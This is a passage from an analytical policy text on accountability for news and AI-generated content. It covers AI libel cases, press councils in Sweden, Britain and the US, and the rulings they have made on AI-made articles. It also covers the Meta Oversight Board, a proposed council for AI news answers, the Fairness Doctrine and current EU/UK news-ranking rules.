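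The quickest fix for a libel by AI is often to block the person's name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose the bribery. Users later found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write his name. The block prevented the libel, but it also hid his real record as a whistleblower and affected everyone else called Brian Hood. A statute could allow such a block for a few days while the company worked on a more precise fix.

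Limiting damages raises a question of fairness. Wolf River could still recover the $150,000 contract if it proved its case, since that is a financial loss. A private person whose neighbours wrongly believed they were a child abuser might have lost no money, and would get nothing for the harm to their reputation. California accepts this result partly because a conspicuous correction can undo some of the harm. If an AI company can't find the people who received the false answer, the case for limiting its damages is much weaker.

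### A wire-service defence for borrowed AI text

If newspapers that publish AI text argued that they rely on software as they rely on a news agency, most would lose under the conditions that followed from *Layne*.

| Condition | AP story | Text from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A reputable supplier of news | Yes: it employs reporters and answers for the story | Doubtful: the company did not report or edit the story |
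| No reason to doubt the text | Usually | No: the supplier warns that it may be wrong |
| No substantial change | Yes, if printed as received | Possible, but the chatbot may have changed what its own sources said |

The supplier's warning helped OpenAI win against Walters because a careful user would have checked the answer. Given such a warning, Ars Technica could hardly have claimed that it had no reason to doubt the quotations its reporter took from an AI tool. If courts excused the AI company because it had warned the newspaper, and the newspaper because it had trusted the AI company, the person they had libelled could recover damages from neither.

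The defence makes more sense when an agency sells AI-written reports as its own news. The AP takes responsibility for its automated earnings stories and corrects them, so a small radio station that reads one out should have the same protection it has for any other AP story. The injured company could still sue the agency.

An AI company might claim the defence when its assistant repeats an agency's false report. An assistant that quotes the report word for word, names the agency and stops repeating the report after a withdrawal notice acts much as a newspaper does. But assistants normally paraphrase, and the answers about Grybniak show how a paraphrase can turn an accusation into a court's finding. To show that any mistake was the agency's, as the newspaper in *Layne* could, an AI company would need to keep both the original dispatch and the assistant's answer.

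## Press councils in Sweden, Britain and the United States

A libel case can take years and cost more than most people own. A press council charges complainants nothing but offers a smaller remedy, usually requiring a newspaper that loses to publish the outcome. Publishers have often set up councils because politicians were threatening to legislate.

### Sweden's duty to print the ruling

In 1916 associations of Swedish editors, journalists and newspaper publishers founded a press council as a court of honour for their trade. In 1969, while politicians were discussing stricter privacy laws, they added members from outside the press and appointed an ombudsman to deal with the public. Medieombudsmannen's *Årsberättelse 2022* (2023), the ombudsman's annual report, describes the office as part of the media's system of self-regulation, not a court or a public authority. The office exists to give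 redress to people whom publicity has harmed.

Someone with a complaint writes to the ombudsman, who first tries to arrange a correction or a reply. If that fails, the ombudsman hears the editor's side and either dismisses the complaint or passes it to the council, which a judge chairs. A newspaper that loses must promptly print the ruling in a prominent place and pay a fee towards the council's running costs. The complainant receives no money.

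A printed ruling, like a good correction, reaches roughly the same readers as the story. It also takes the decision to publish away from the editor, who may have reason to keep quiet. The ombudsman always knows whom to write to, because Swedish law requires each newspaper to name one responsible editor. That editor answers in court for everything in the newspaper, and nobody has the same role for an AI assistant.

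The system protects only people personally affected by a story, so a false report about a distant war or a vaccine may give nobody in Sweden grounds to complain.

### Britain's last chances

A Royal Commission recommended a council for the British press in 1949. Publishers delayed until an MP introduced a bill to create one by law, and the General Council of the Press began work in 1953 with members drawn entirely from the industry. In 1962 a second commission told the press to admit outsiders or face legislation, and the council soon had lay members and a former judge as chairman.

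By the late 1980s many politicians had lost patience with tabloid intrusions into private life. A committee under the lawyer David Calcutt proposed in 1990 to give newspapers one more chance, with a statutory tribunal to follow if they failed. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) opened at the start of 1991, with a code that editors had written. Two years later Calcutt concluded that the PCC had failed and called for the tribunal, but the government never created it.

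The PCC survived until the phone-hacking scandal. People working for the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, had been listening to other people's voicemail. A reporter and a private investigator went to prison for it in 2007, and the newspaper blamed them alone. When *The Guardian* reported in 2009 that the practice had been much more widespread, the PCC, which could not force anyone to hand over documents, made inquiries and found no new evidence. In July 2011 *The Guardian* revealed that the tabloid had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The owner closed the newspaper within days, the PCC withdrew its findings, and the government asked a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to hold an inquiry.

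In his November 2012 report, Leveson proposed that the press set up a new regulator and that a separate body regularly check whether it was independent and effective. To encourage newspapers to join, Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Oxford University Press' *Fragmentation of press regulation* explains that under this section, a newspaper outside a recognised regulator could win a libel case and still be unable to recover its costs, which can exceed £1 million.

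That was a serious objection, and most large publishers also saw official recognition as a step towards state control. In 2014 they launched the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never sought recognition. The *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* stayed out of IPSO. A smaller regulator, Impress, won recognition in 2016. Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

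On paper, IPSO is much stronger than the PCC. Publishers sign contracts with IPSO, which can fine them up to £1 million for serious and systemic breaches of the code. It can also open an investigation without a complaint, demand documents and interview editors on tape. No serving editor sits on its board. But an industry-run company sets IPSO's budget, and changes to the code need the agreement of most of the publishers who fund IPSO.

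In *Professor Arday, IPSO, and the press*, the media law professor Wragg writes that IPSO has never used its penalties. Wragg thinks it can't risk using them because offended members would leave, as the publisher Northern & Shell left the PCC. The article appeared on the website of Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher regulation. But IPSO had also not used its powers of investigation by June 2022, according to the account from Oxford University Press, which takes no side. Fear of losing members is a plausible reason, though IPSO's defenders would answer that no breach has been serious enough.

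In each earlier round, the press conceded roughly what it took to remove the threat of a law, and the cycle may be starting again. Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor, died in August 2026 after weeks of intense coverage of accusations against him. More than 50 MPs and peers asked IPSO to say whether the coverage had been proportionate (Barber, 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate*). Asked whether she would back press regulation, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public (Taylor, 2026, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*).

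### Why the National News Council closed

The National News Council opened in New York in 1973 on the recommendation of a study group convened by the Twentieth Century Fund, a foundation. It heard complaints about the wire services, the television networks and other national news organisations. Foundations provided much of its money. It had no power over anyone and relied on newspapers and broadcasters to publicise its findings.

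*The New York Times* refused to cooperate with the council from the start. Its publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, feared that a council would get the public used to the idea of regulating the press at a time when the Nixon administration was openly hostile to the press. Several other leading news organisations stayed away or paid the council little attention. Few people therefore heard of its rulings, which gave editors even less reason to respond to it. Its last president, Richard Salant, had run CBS News and knew the industry well, but he could not win its support. The council dissolved in 1984.

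American publishers could ignore the council because they had no reason to fear legislation. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law in 1974, when the council was a year old, and after that no politician could credibly threaten to set up a press tribunal. British publishers faced that threat on and off for sixty years.

| | Sweden | Britain (IPSO) | National News Council |
|---|---|---|---|
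| Hold on members | Nearly all major outlets take part through their trade bodies | Contracts, which publishers can decline to renew | None |
| Money | The media, plus fees from outlets that lose | A levy on publishers, whose company sets the budget | Largely foundations |
| Code | Published, written by the industry | Published, with changes subject to publishers' approval | No code; it judged case by case |
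| Sanction | Printing the ruling and paying a fee | Ordering a correction or ruling and its position; fines, so far unused | Publicity, if others provided it |

A council evidently needs members who can't easily leave, funders who don't control it, a published code and a sanction. The first two requirements conflict. Foundation money kept the American council independent of the press, but newspapers that hadn't contributed could ignore it without losing anything. British publishers pay and take part, but their funding gives them a say in the code. A levy fixed several years in advance would help, because a publisher could not then cut the budget during an awkward case.

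The duty to print a ruling has had more effect in practice than the fine. Printing a ruling costs a publication little, so a council can require it regularly without driving anyone out.

### Old codes for new tools

Councils have so far treated AI as a tool that newspapers use and mostly applied their existing codes to it. The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on Artificial Intelligence* leaves publications with editorial responsibility for everything they publish and requires a person to check any AI-generated material. Complaints must be based on the press code, not the note.

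The Swiss Press Council adopted guidelines in January 2024 that also leave final responsibility with journalists and editors. They should label AI-generated content and know, assess and name its sources as they would for any other article. The sourcing condition is hard to meet when a language model writes without retrieval, because the model can't identify which of its training texts a sentence came from. A journalist who wants to comply has to find a source for each claim afterwards.

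According to Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO's code likewise applies to everything its members publish, however they produced it. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* place responsibility earlier, treating the decision to adopt an AI system as an editorial one. Somebody, typically the editor-in-chief, should answer for the outcome.

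A case that didn't involve AI shows how strict this responsibility can be. In 2025 the Austrian newspaper *Kurier* printed an interview with Clint Eastwood that a freelance journalist had assembled from his old remarks. The newspaper's lawyer argued that nobody could expect such a mistake from an experienced journalist. The Austrian press council replied that it didn't have to decide whether the editors could have noticed, because otherwise a newspaper could always blame the freelancer. The *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025*, which describes the ruling, adds that a newspaper is responsible even for errors in guest columns. By the same reasoning, a newspaper could not blame a language model for assembling an interview from old quotations.

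### Rulings on AI-made text and pictures

The German council's early case concerned a special issue of the magazine *Lisa* with 99 pasta recipes, in which software had generated both the recipes and the pictures of the dishes. The council reprimanded the magazine because readers would take the pictures for photographs of real food (Deutscher Presserat, *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden*, 2023). Labelling the pictures as illustrations would have met the code.

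In a worse case, in March 2026, the same council reprimanded the German edition of *Business Insider* for publishing an AI-written first-person account under a woman's name. The article described working from home with a small child as fulfilling but lonely. The site later deleted it. According to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council found breaches of the duties to be truthful, to take care and to correct errors. Fact-checking would not have saved the article, because its whole point was that someone had lived through the experience.

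IPSO dealt with an article whose origin nobody would explain. On 25 May 2025 *The Telegraph* reported on its website that a couple earning £345,000 a year could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Readers found that the family photographs were stock pictures from 2012 and 2014, and doubted that such a family would balk at paying its gardener another £15 a year. The newspaper removed the article after seven hours and apologised 24 days after publishing it. It said it could not verify the details, but that AI had not created the story.

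IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) records that the newspaper declined to tell IPSO how the article had come to appear, citing confidential internal investigations. The complaints committee still upheld the complaint, because a newspaper must be able to show what it did to avoid publishing false information and *The Telegraph* had produced no evidence of adequate checks. The committee decided that a correction would be insufficient, since the newspaper could not say which parts of the article were true. It required *The Telegraph* to publish the ruling as a separate article, with a link in the top half of its home page for 24 hours.

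The committee never had to decide whether a machine wrote the article, which is fortunate because neither a detector nor an editor's denial could have settled the question. Asking for evidence of checks works equally well for a careless reporter, a dishonest freelance and a language model. The ruling is less impressive as an investigation. The case took almost nine months, and readers still don't know how the family got into the article, even though IPSO can demand documents and question journalists in a standards investigation.

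A quick correction can be a complete defence. In November 2025 *Agenda*, a current affairs programme on the Swedish public broadcaster SVT, mistakenly showed an AI-generated clip. SVT (2026) reports that Sweden's broadcasting review board, a state body separate from the press council, cleared the programme because it had corrected the error immediately.

Press councils have still issued few rulings on AI. France's council issued its first opinion on the use of AI only in 2025 (Blocman, 2025, *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation*). The *Business Insider* case was one of 19 reprimands from the German council's March meetings, and most of the others were about ordinary failings such as hidden advertising. The small number of rulings is weak evidence that AI causes few problems, because councils depend mostly on complaints and readers seldom know that AI wrote an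 article. Some cases come out in other ways, as in June 2026, when two leading German newspapers deleted AI-made articles (DW, 2026, *AI scandal rocks the German media*).

Press councils also have little influence over some publishers. Press Gazette reports that a search-marketing agency bought the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider, dismissed staff and replaced them with AI writers with fake biographies and photographs. The sites then published many stories about casinos. An owner like that has little reason to join a council or care about its criticism.

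### Complaints by the thousand

AI has also made complaining easier. In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about coverage of one man, Misan Harriman, the chairman of London's Southbank Centre. He had commented on a knife attack on two Jewish men, and several newspapers reported his remarks as a conspiracy theory. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) lists 8,237 complaints about *The Telegraph*, 8,091 about the *Express*, 7,580 about the *Daily Mail* and 903 about *The Times*. In all of 2025, IPSO received 6,534 complaints on all subjects, according to Press Gazette.

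The complaints came through NewsCord, a website that writes a detailed letter for each user at the click of a button. IPSO found that the same person often seemed to have sent several differently worded complaints about one article. Some people objected that they hadn't known their details would go to IPSO. IPSO suspected that AI had written many of the letters, and asked the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, how to handle them.

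NewsCord's founder, Nima Akram, gave a different account in The New Arab's *UK press regulator to investigate 'smear campaign' against pro-Palestine advocate Misan Harriman* (2026). He said that users had consented and that AI only personalised a template. He also believed that the number of complaints had made IPSO act. That is doubtful, because IPSO took forward Harriman's own complaints under its ordinary procedure, and a single complaint from him, as the person in the story, would probably have been enough.

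One employee spending five minutes on each of 25,000 letters would need about 2,080 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A council can avoid most of this by treating all letters about one article as a single case. IPSO already picks a lead complainant when many people object to the same story, as it did with *The Telegraph*'s family. The German council did something similar with 328 letters about a report on *Bild*'s website, which Deutscher Presserat's *Mehr als 300 Zuschriften* (2025) refers to as one complaint. Sweden's rule goes further and allows cases only from people the story affected.

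But grouping letters requires a person or software to recognise when differently worded letters make the same point, and to notice any that contain new evidence. AI-written letters make this harder. Wong, who handles complaints at IPSO, describes in *Use of AI by IPSO complainants* letters that cite clauses that are not in the code or powers that IPSO does not have. Others repeat themselves or lose the complainant's main point. Wong still recommends AI for translation and spelling, and it may well help people who would otherwise not complain.

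Not every increase in press complaints comes from AI. Complaints in Switzerland rose from 130 in 2024 to 178 in 2025, according to Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), but had already reached 181 in 2020, before chatbots were in common use.

Press councils are starting to use AI themselves. The Australian Press Council is testing licensed AI software to help handle complaints, without entering complainants' personal data. Staff and council members still decide whether to accept each complaint and what its outcome should be. It seems sensible to use such software to sort duplicates, provided that a person checks a sample of the complaints it sets aside. Otherwise a council could reject a well-founded complaint because it resembled many unfounded ones.

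### Meta's Oversight Board as a model

All this guidance assumes that a publisher stands between the software and the reader. When an AI assistant answers a question directly, no publisher is involved, so a complaint about the answer has to go to the company that runs the assistant or to court.

Facebook, now Meta, created something like a press council for itself in 2020, when it opened its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on its platforms. The board's members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board's first years, so that it could not cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post. It can also recommend rule changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

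The board's recommendations matter more than its rulings on single posts. In 2022 users sent it about 1.3 million appeals and it published a dozen full decisions, too few for it to work as a complaints service. But one well-chosen case can change how Meta treats millions of posts. In February 2024 the board ruled on a video of President Biden edited to make him appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. It agreed that Meta could leave the video up, because Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said. It also called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for a wider range of altered material. Meta announced such labels two months later.

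Meta still controls what the board can rule on. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first referring the changes to the board, which could only criticise them afterwards. The trust protects the board's independence while its money lasts, but Meta chooses whether to add more. A newspaper owner who left the PCC could at least expect criticism from rivals who had stayed, but Meta has no fellow members to criticise it if it leaves.

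### A council for several companies

The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 has proposed social media councils that would resemble press councils more closely. Each council would include several platforms, along with journalists, academics and civil society groups. It would apply a public code based on human rights law, and the platforms would agree in advance to follow its decisions. David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on free expression, supported the idea in 2018.

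Such a council could give people a hearing without giving a government control over speech. It could also deal with misleading material that breaks no law, and companies would have consistent rulings to follow. But membership would be voluntary, a few large companies would provide most of the money, and people in different countries disagree about what a fair decision is. If every platform followed the same mistaken ruling, there would be nowhere left to publish the suppressed material.

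A council for AI news answers would avoid part of that last problem, since it would judge whether a company's own answers were accurate and properly attributed, not which users could speak. It could cover errors that courts rarely address, such as an outdated death toll or a made-up quotation. Press councils' past rulings would be a good basis for its first code. In March 2026, for example, the German council reprimanded *Berliner Zeitung*'s website for falsely reporting that Afghan women had missed a flight to Germany because they were shopping. They had missed it because a wheelchair that one of them needed was not available. The site had relied on a single other outlet and left the story up even after that outlet reported that the claim was false. An AI assistant could easily make both mistakes in one answer.

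The method from the *Telegraph* case would also apply to AI assistants. Suppose an assistant has told people that police arrested the mayor of Eastmere, and the mayor complains. The council could ask which documents the assistant had retrieved, what the company had done to prevent false accusations, and how often the claim still appeared when testers asked about it. It would not have to work out how the model produced the sentence. If the company had no records to show, the company would lose. The equivalent of Sweden's printed ruling would be a notice in the affected conversations, if the company could still find them.

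Existing press councils are probably the wrong bodies to judge AI companies. Publishers finance the councils, and they also sell articles to AI companies, compete with them for readers and sometimes sue them. An AI company could reasonably object to these conflicts of interest. A separate council could include a minority of editors alongside engineers and members of the public, and be funded by a trust, as the Oversight Board is.

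Persuading the companies to join would be the hardest part. There are only a handful of large ones. If five paid equal shares, the council would lose a fifth of its budget if one left, so it would have even more reason than IPSO to avoid offending its members. Most of the big Western AI companies are American, and the National News Council failed when leading American news organisations saw no penalty for staying away.

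AI companies want publishers' articles, so publishers could make council membership a condition of licensing them, with rulings binding for the length of the contract. Competition authorities might object if publishers agreed on this condition together, and it would not affect a company that crawls the open web without a licence. Legislators could also encourage companies to join by offering lower libel damages to members that promptly correct false answers. Unlike section 40, which could have penalised publishers even when their stories were true, this would not penalise companies for true answers.

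Another possible reward is prominence on social media. In June 2026 the British government published a consultation paper on making platforms display trustworthy news prominently, and the government will need criteria for which publishers count as trustworthy. According to Petley, in *Questions of Trust*, *The Telegraph* fears that publications may have to accept new rules to qualify, and calls this "press regulation by stealth". Petley, who supports the plan, thinks the warnings are overblown. The newspaper is right, though, that rules attached to a benefit can become compulsory in practice if publishers can't do without it, as American newspapers found with cheap postage in 1912.

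Slow rulings would be a problem even for a council with willing members. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a case as slow as *The Telegraph*'s could end in a ruling on a product that no longer existed. The council's order would have to cover the false claim and the kind of error behind it, and require the company to run the same tests on each new model before release.

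## The Fairness Doctrine and the ranking of news

A British newspaper can leave its press council and keep publishing, but an American radio station has needed a government licence to broadcast since Congress required one in 1927. Regulators later used the licence to impose the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views on public issues. The doctrine is probably the closest precedent for a rule about which news a feed shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, notes that would-be regulators now borrow openly from broadcasting history.

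### Licences for a crowded spectrum

Nearby radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, a problem newspapers don't have. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not punish a Chicago station for moving to a frequency he hadn't assigned to it. Over the following months about 200 new stations went on the air, some existing ones changed frequency or raised their power, and many listeners heard little but interference.

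The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to decide who could broadcast, on which frequency and at what power, for up to three years at a time. The commission had to choose between applicants according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and soon began to consider what they broadcast. The argument for giving broadcasters public duties was that the government had let a few people use frequencies that others wanted and could not have. It had given newspapers nothing similar, and Americans had long understood the First Amendment to forbid licensing the press.

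The economist Ronald Coase objected in 1959 that land, labour and paper are scarce too, and nobody thinks this entitles the government to supervise newspapers. An auction could have allocated frequencies without any review of programmes. Licensing also gave officials leverage over speech from early on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's examples include the commission's fight in the early 1930s with Bob Shuler, an outspoken Los Angeles preacher who ran his own station, and the Roosevelt administration's attempt to keep newspapers that opposed the New Deal out of radio.

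### Red Lion and the right to answer

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the first commission in 1934, adopted the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. *Fairness Deregulated* (Myerson, 2023) presents this decision as an effort to streamline radio regulation. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the doctrine required stations to cover public issues and to give each side of those issues fair coverage.

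The Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover opposing views, but not to give them equal time. A station that broadcast a talk against a new dam could interview a supporter of its choice the following week. From 1963, it had to provide the time free if nobody would pay for the other side.

A stricter rule applied to personal attacks. Under the version the FCC wrote down in 1967, a station that attacked someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue had a week to notify that person, send a tape, transcript or summary of the attack, and offer time for a reply. Ordinary newscasts were exempt.

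The Supreme Court case began in November 1964, when a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. The FCC told the station to send Cook a transcript and give him time to reply, whether or not he would pay for it. As under the French right of reply, Cook did not have to show that the attack was false. At the hearing, counsel told the Court that the FCC had treated both the truth of the broadcast and Hargis's good faith as irrelevant.

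The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's Fairness Doctrine in 1969. It reasoned that nobody had a right to monopolise a scarce frequency and that listeners' rights came before the broadcaster's. The stations had warned that they would drop controversial subjects to avoid giving away airtime. The Court called this danger "at best speculative" and added that the FCC had the authority to guard against it. Five years later, in *Tornillo*, the Court refused to allow a similar duty to be imposed on newspapers.

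The FCC repealed the doctrine in August 1987. According to Pew Research Center, it had concluded that cable television had eased the scarcity and that the doctrine might be discouraging broadcasters from covering important issues. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The personal attack rule survived until 2000. Magarian (2012) notes that the same court then ordered the FCC to abolish the rule because the agency had never ruled on requests to reconsider it. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

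### Did stations avoid controversy?

Broadcasters said the Fairness Doctrine made them cautious about what they covered. The CBS anchor Dan Rather told the FCC that he remembered newsroom conversations about how regulators would view a particular report. Such testimony is some evidence of caution, but CBS wanted the doctrine abolished, and it is hard to count the programmes that broadcasters chose not to make.

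Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, looked for the effect in the radio market. They reasoned that the prospect of having to give opponents free airtime discouraged stations from airing controversial speech. If so, stations should have offered more news and talk after the doctrine's repeal. They compared station formats before and after deregulation and found that informational programming grew sharply.

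The timing fits their explanation, but the repeal applied to every station nationwide at once, so no similar stations remained under the doctrine for comparison. Other changes also encouraged talk radio in those years. Music listeners were moving to FM for its better sound, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, and satellites made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Talk grew mostly on AM, although the doctrine had applied to both bands, which suggests repeal was at most part of the cause.

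A station's format is also a crude measure of what the doctrine was meant to achieve. A station that switched from country music to a host with one political outlook counts as a gain in information, even if its listeners never hear the other side. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the doctrine reduced the amount of political talk, but it provides little evidence on whether listeners heard a wider range of views before 1987 or after.

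Defenders could answer that a station had no right to stay silent on public issues, since the first duty required it to cover them. The Supreme Court gave this answer in *Red Lion*, but the FCC rarely enforced this duty. It appears to have found a station in breach only once, in 1976, over a West Virginia radio station's failure to cover strip mining.

They could also point out that the FCC rejected most complaints. But a complaint could be expensive even if the station won. Suppose a controversial programme earned a station $100 more than music, one programme in 20 drew a complaint, and each complaint cost $3,000 in lawyers' fees and free airtime. The expected cost per programme would be

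$$\frac{1}{20} \times 3{,}000 = 150 \text{ dollars}$$

The station would do better to play music, even if the FCC never punished anyone. A large network could absorb such costs far more easily than a station as small as the one in Red Lion.

The doctrine sometimes gave people a hearing they would not otherwise have had. In 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, and stations had to broadcast anti-smoking messages for free. Cigarette consumption per person fell over the next few years. Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, and their allies used the doctrine in a long campaign against the television station WLBT, which had kept supporters of civil rights off the air. A court took away the station's licence in 1969. In both cases the excluded side was easy to identify, which made a duty of fairness easier to apply.

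### Complaints as a political weapon

Politicians found that they could burden their opponents with the cost of complaints. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised complaints against conservative stations during the Kennedy and Johnson administrations. Bill Ruder, an assistant commerce secretary under Kennedy, told him the strategy was "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Friendly linked Cook's request for airtime to this campaign, although Cook said he had acted on his own. The Supreme Court decided *Red Lion* without knowing about the campaign.

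Republicans saw the same opportunity. In 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, suggested in a memo that the White House have the FCC officially monitor the networks for fairness. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the abuse as bipartisan.

Support for the doctrine was bipartisan too. Conservative campaigners, including Phyllis Schlafly, defended it in the 1980s because they thought the networks would otherwise ignore them. Their support counts against the claim that the doctrine was simply a device for silencing the right, but officials with a political interest could still influence the agency that renewed the licences.

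### What today's ranking laws compel

Europe and Britain have since created new duties for companies that rank news. The duties cover explanations, choice and fair procedures, but none requires a company to show people a contrasting view.

| Law | What it compels | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms explain how they recommend items, and very large ones offer an option without profiling | Dutch courts have ordered Meta to make users' choices last |
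| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Very large platforms warn media outlets, give reasons and wait 24 hours before removing their content | Guidelines since February; unclear whether any outlet has stopped a removal |
| UK fair ranking requirement | Google ranks by objective criteria, announces important changes and hears complaints | None, because it takes effect on 17 December |
| UK publisher requirement | Google lets publishers keep their content out of its generative AI and attributes what it uses | Imposed in June; some controls still to come |

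*Profiling* means using data about a person to predict what they will click. A feed without profiling might show the newest posts first. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the option to use such a feed and returned people to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Amsterdam District Court found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act and ordered it to keep each user's choice. Meta argued that any order should end with the Dutch election at the end of October and that the changes would take at least six months.

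Meta introduced the changes the court had ordered for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders do not protect users in other countries.

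The option of an unprofiled feed also does less than its supporters may hope. Bits of Freedom complained that the unprofiled version lacked important functions, but the appeal court did not rule on this because the group had attached no claim to the complaint. A company can therefore offer the option and still make it unattractive. Fabbri asks whether people will use it. The rule helps only those who change a setting, whereas the Fairness Doctrine applied to what every listener heard. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often, and an hour of false reports about an arrest would fill it as quickly as any other feed.

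The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has been slower to deal with ranking. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In November 2026 it directly challenged an engagement-based feed for the first time. It made a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to stop its feed from drawing people into long runs of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials analysed around 20,000 videos and want recommendations to depend on what people say they want rather than how long they watch (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The case is about mental health, and TikTok can still contest the findings, but a similar change to news feeds would reduce the advantage that a sensational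 false story gets from its early clicks.

Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act protects publishers rather than readers. To qualify, an outlet declares that it is editorially independent, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised body such as a press council, and that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) reduces most of this to checkboxes and makes supporting evidence optional. A website that publishes unchecked AI text could still tick the box, though regulators and fact-checkers can report false declarations. Once an outlet qualifies, the platform must hear from it before removing or restricting its content under the platform's own rules. This protection does not seem to cover the most common way for a story to disappear, which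 is a low score from software that predicts few clicks.

The British rules come from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which decided in October 2025 that Google has a powerful and lasting position in search. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not consider, when ranking results, whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial deal with it or has kept its articles out of Google's AI features. Google must give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. If Google's staff remove a publisher's site from the search index, the publisher can use an independent dispute process. The requirement covers both ordinary results and sources shown in AI Overviews.

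Some businesses asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the word's plain meaning was clear enough. That may be true for advertising deals, but editors disagree about whether originality, speed or local knowledge should put one news report above another. Google also has to send the CMA feedback about a change only if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days. If a change hurt all 20 newspapers in one region, their complaints alone would not meet that threshold.

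The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre in Washington, thinks the British package leaves the causes of Google's market power untouched. Google (2026) said during the consultation that it already shows the most relevant, highest-quality results and gives its own products no special treatment. The compliance reports Google must now file should help the CMA test that claim. The CMA's separate *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) may more quickly change what readers see, because it requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute articles clearly and accurately. Controls for individual pages, though, need a nine-month implementation period, according to PPC Land.

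### Attention in place of scarcity

Scarcity of frequencies can't justify any of these rules, because websites don't interfere with each other. But readers' time is scarce online, so a small publisher can post an accurate story immediately and still reach almost nobody. A news app may show a reader ten headlines out of thousands, and the company that picks them has some of the power that a licence gave a radio station in 1949.

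Unlike broadcasters, Google and Apple did not get their audiences from the government, so it cannot present public duties as something owed in return. People can also leave a news app more easily than a would-be broadcaster in 1949 could obtain a frequency, although habit and default settings keep many of them there. In the United States, *Tornillo* is a further obstacle to imposing such duties. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices wrote that a platform's selection and ordering of posts is generally protected expression, but they left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

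European and British law in effect accepts control over attention as a ground for regulation, since it places the heaviest duties on services with very large audiences or entrenched market power. This is a sound basis for duties such as giving notice or hearing an appeal, which officials can enforce without deciding which opinions deserve more room. It is a much weaker one for a duty of balance, because officials can use a company's reach to estimate how much harm a slanted feed could do, but not to decide what an unslanted feed would contain.

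### The letter to Apple

A recent American case suggests how officials might use such a duty. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to Apple's chief executive about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing sources and suppressed right-wing ones. The reports came from the Media Research Center, which CBS News' *FTC warns Apple's Tim Cook over alleged political bias* describes as a right-leaning watchdog. According to the centre's own project, MRC Free Speech America (2026), the letter came after President Trump reshared an article about its study.

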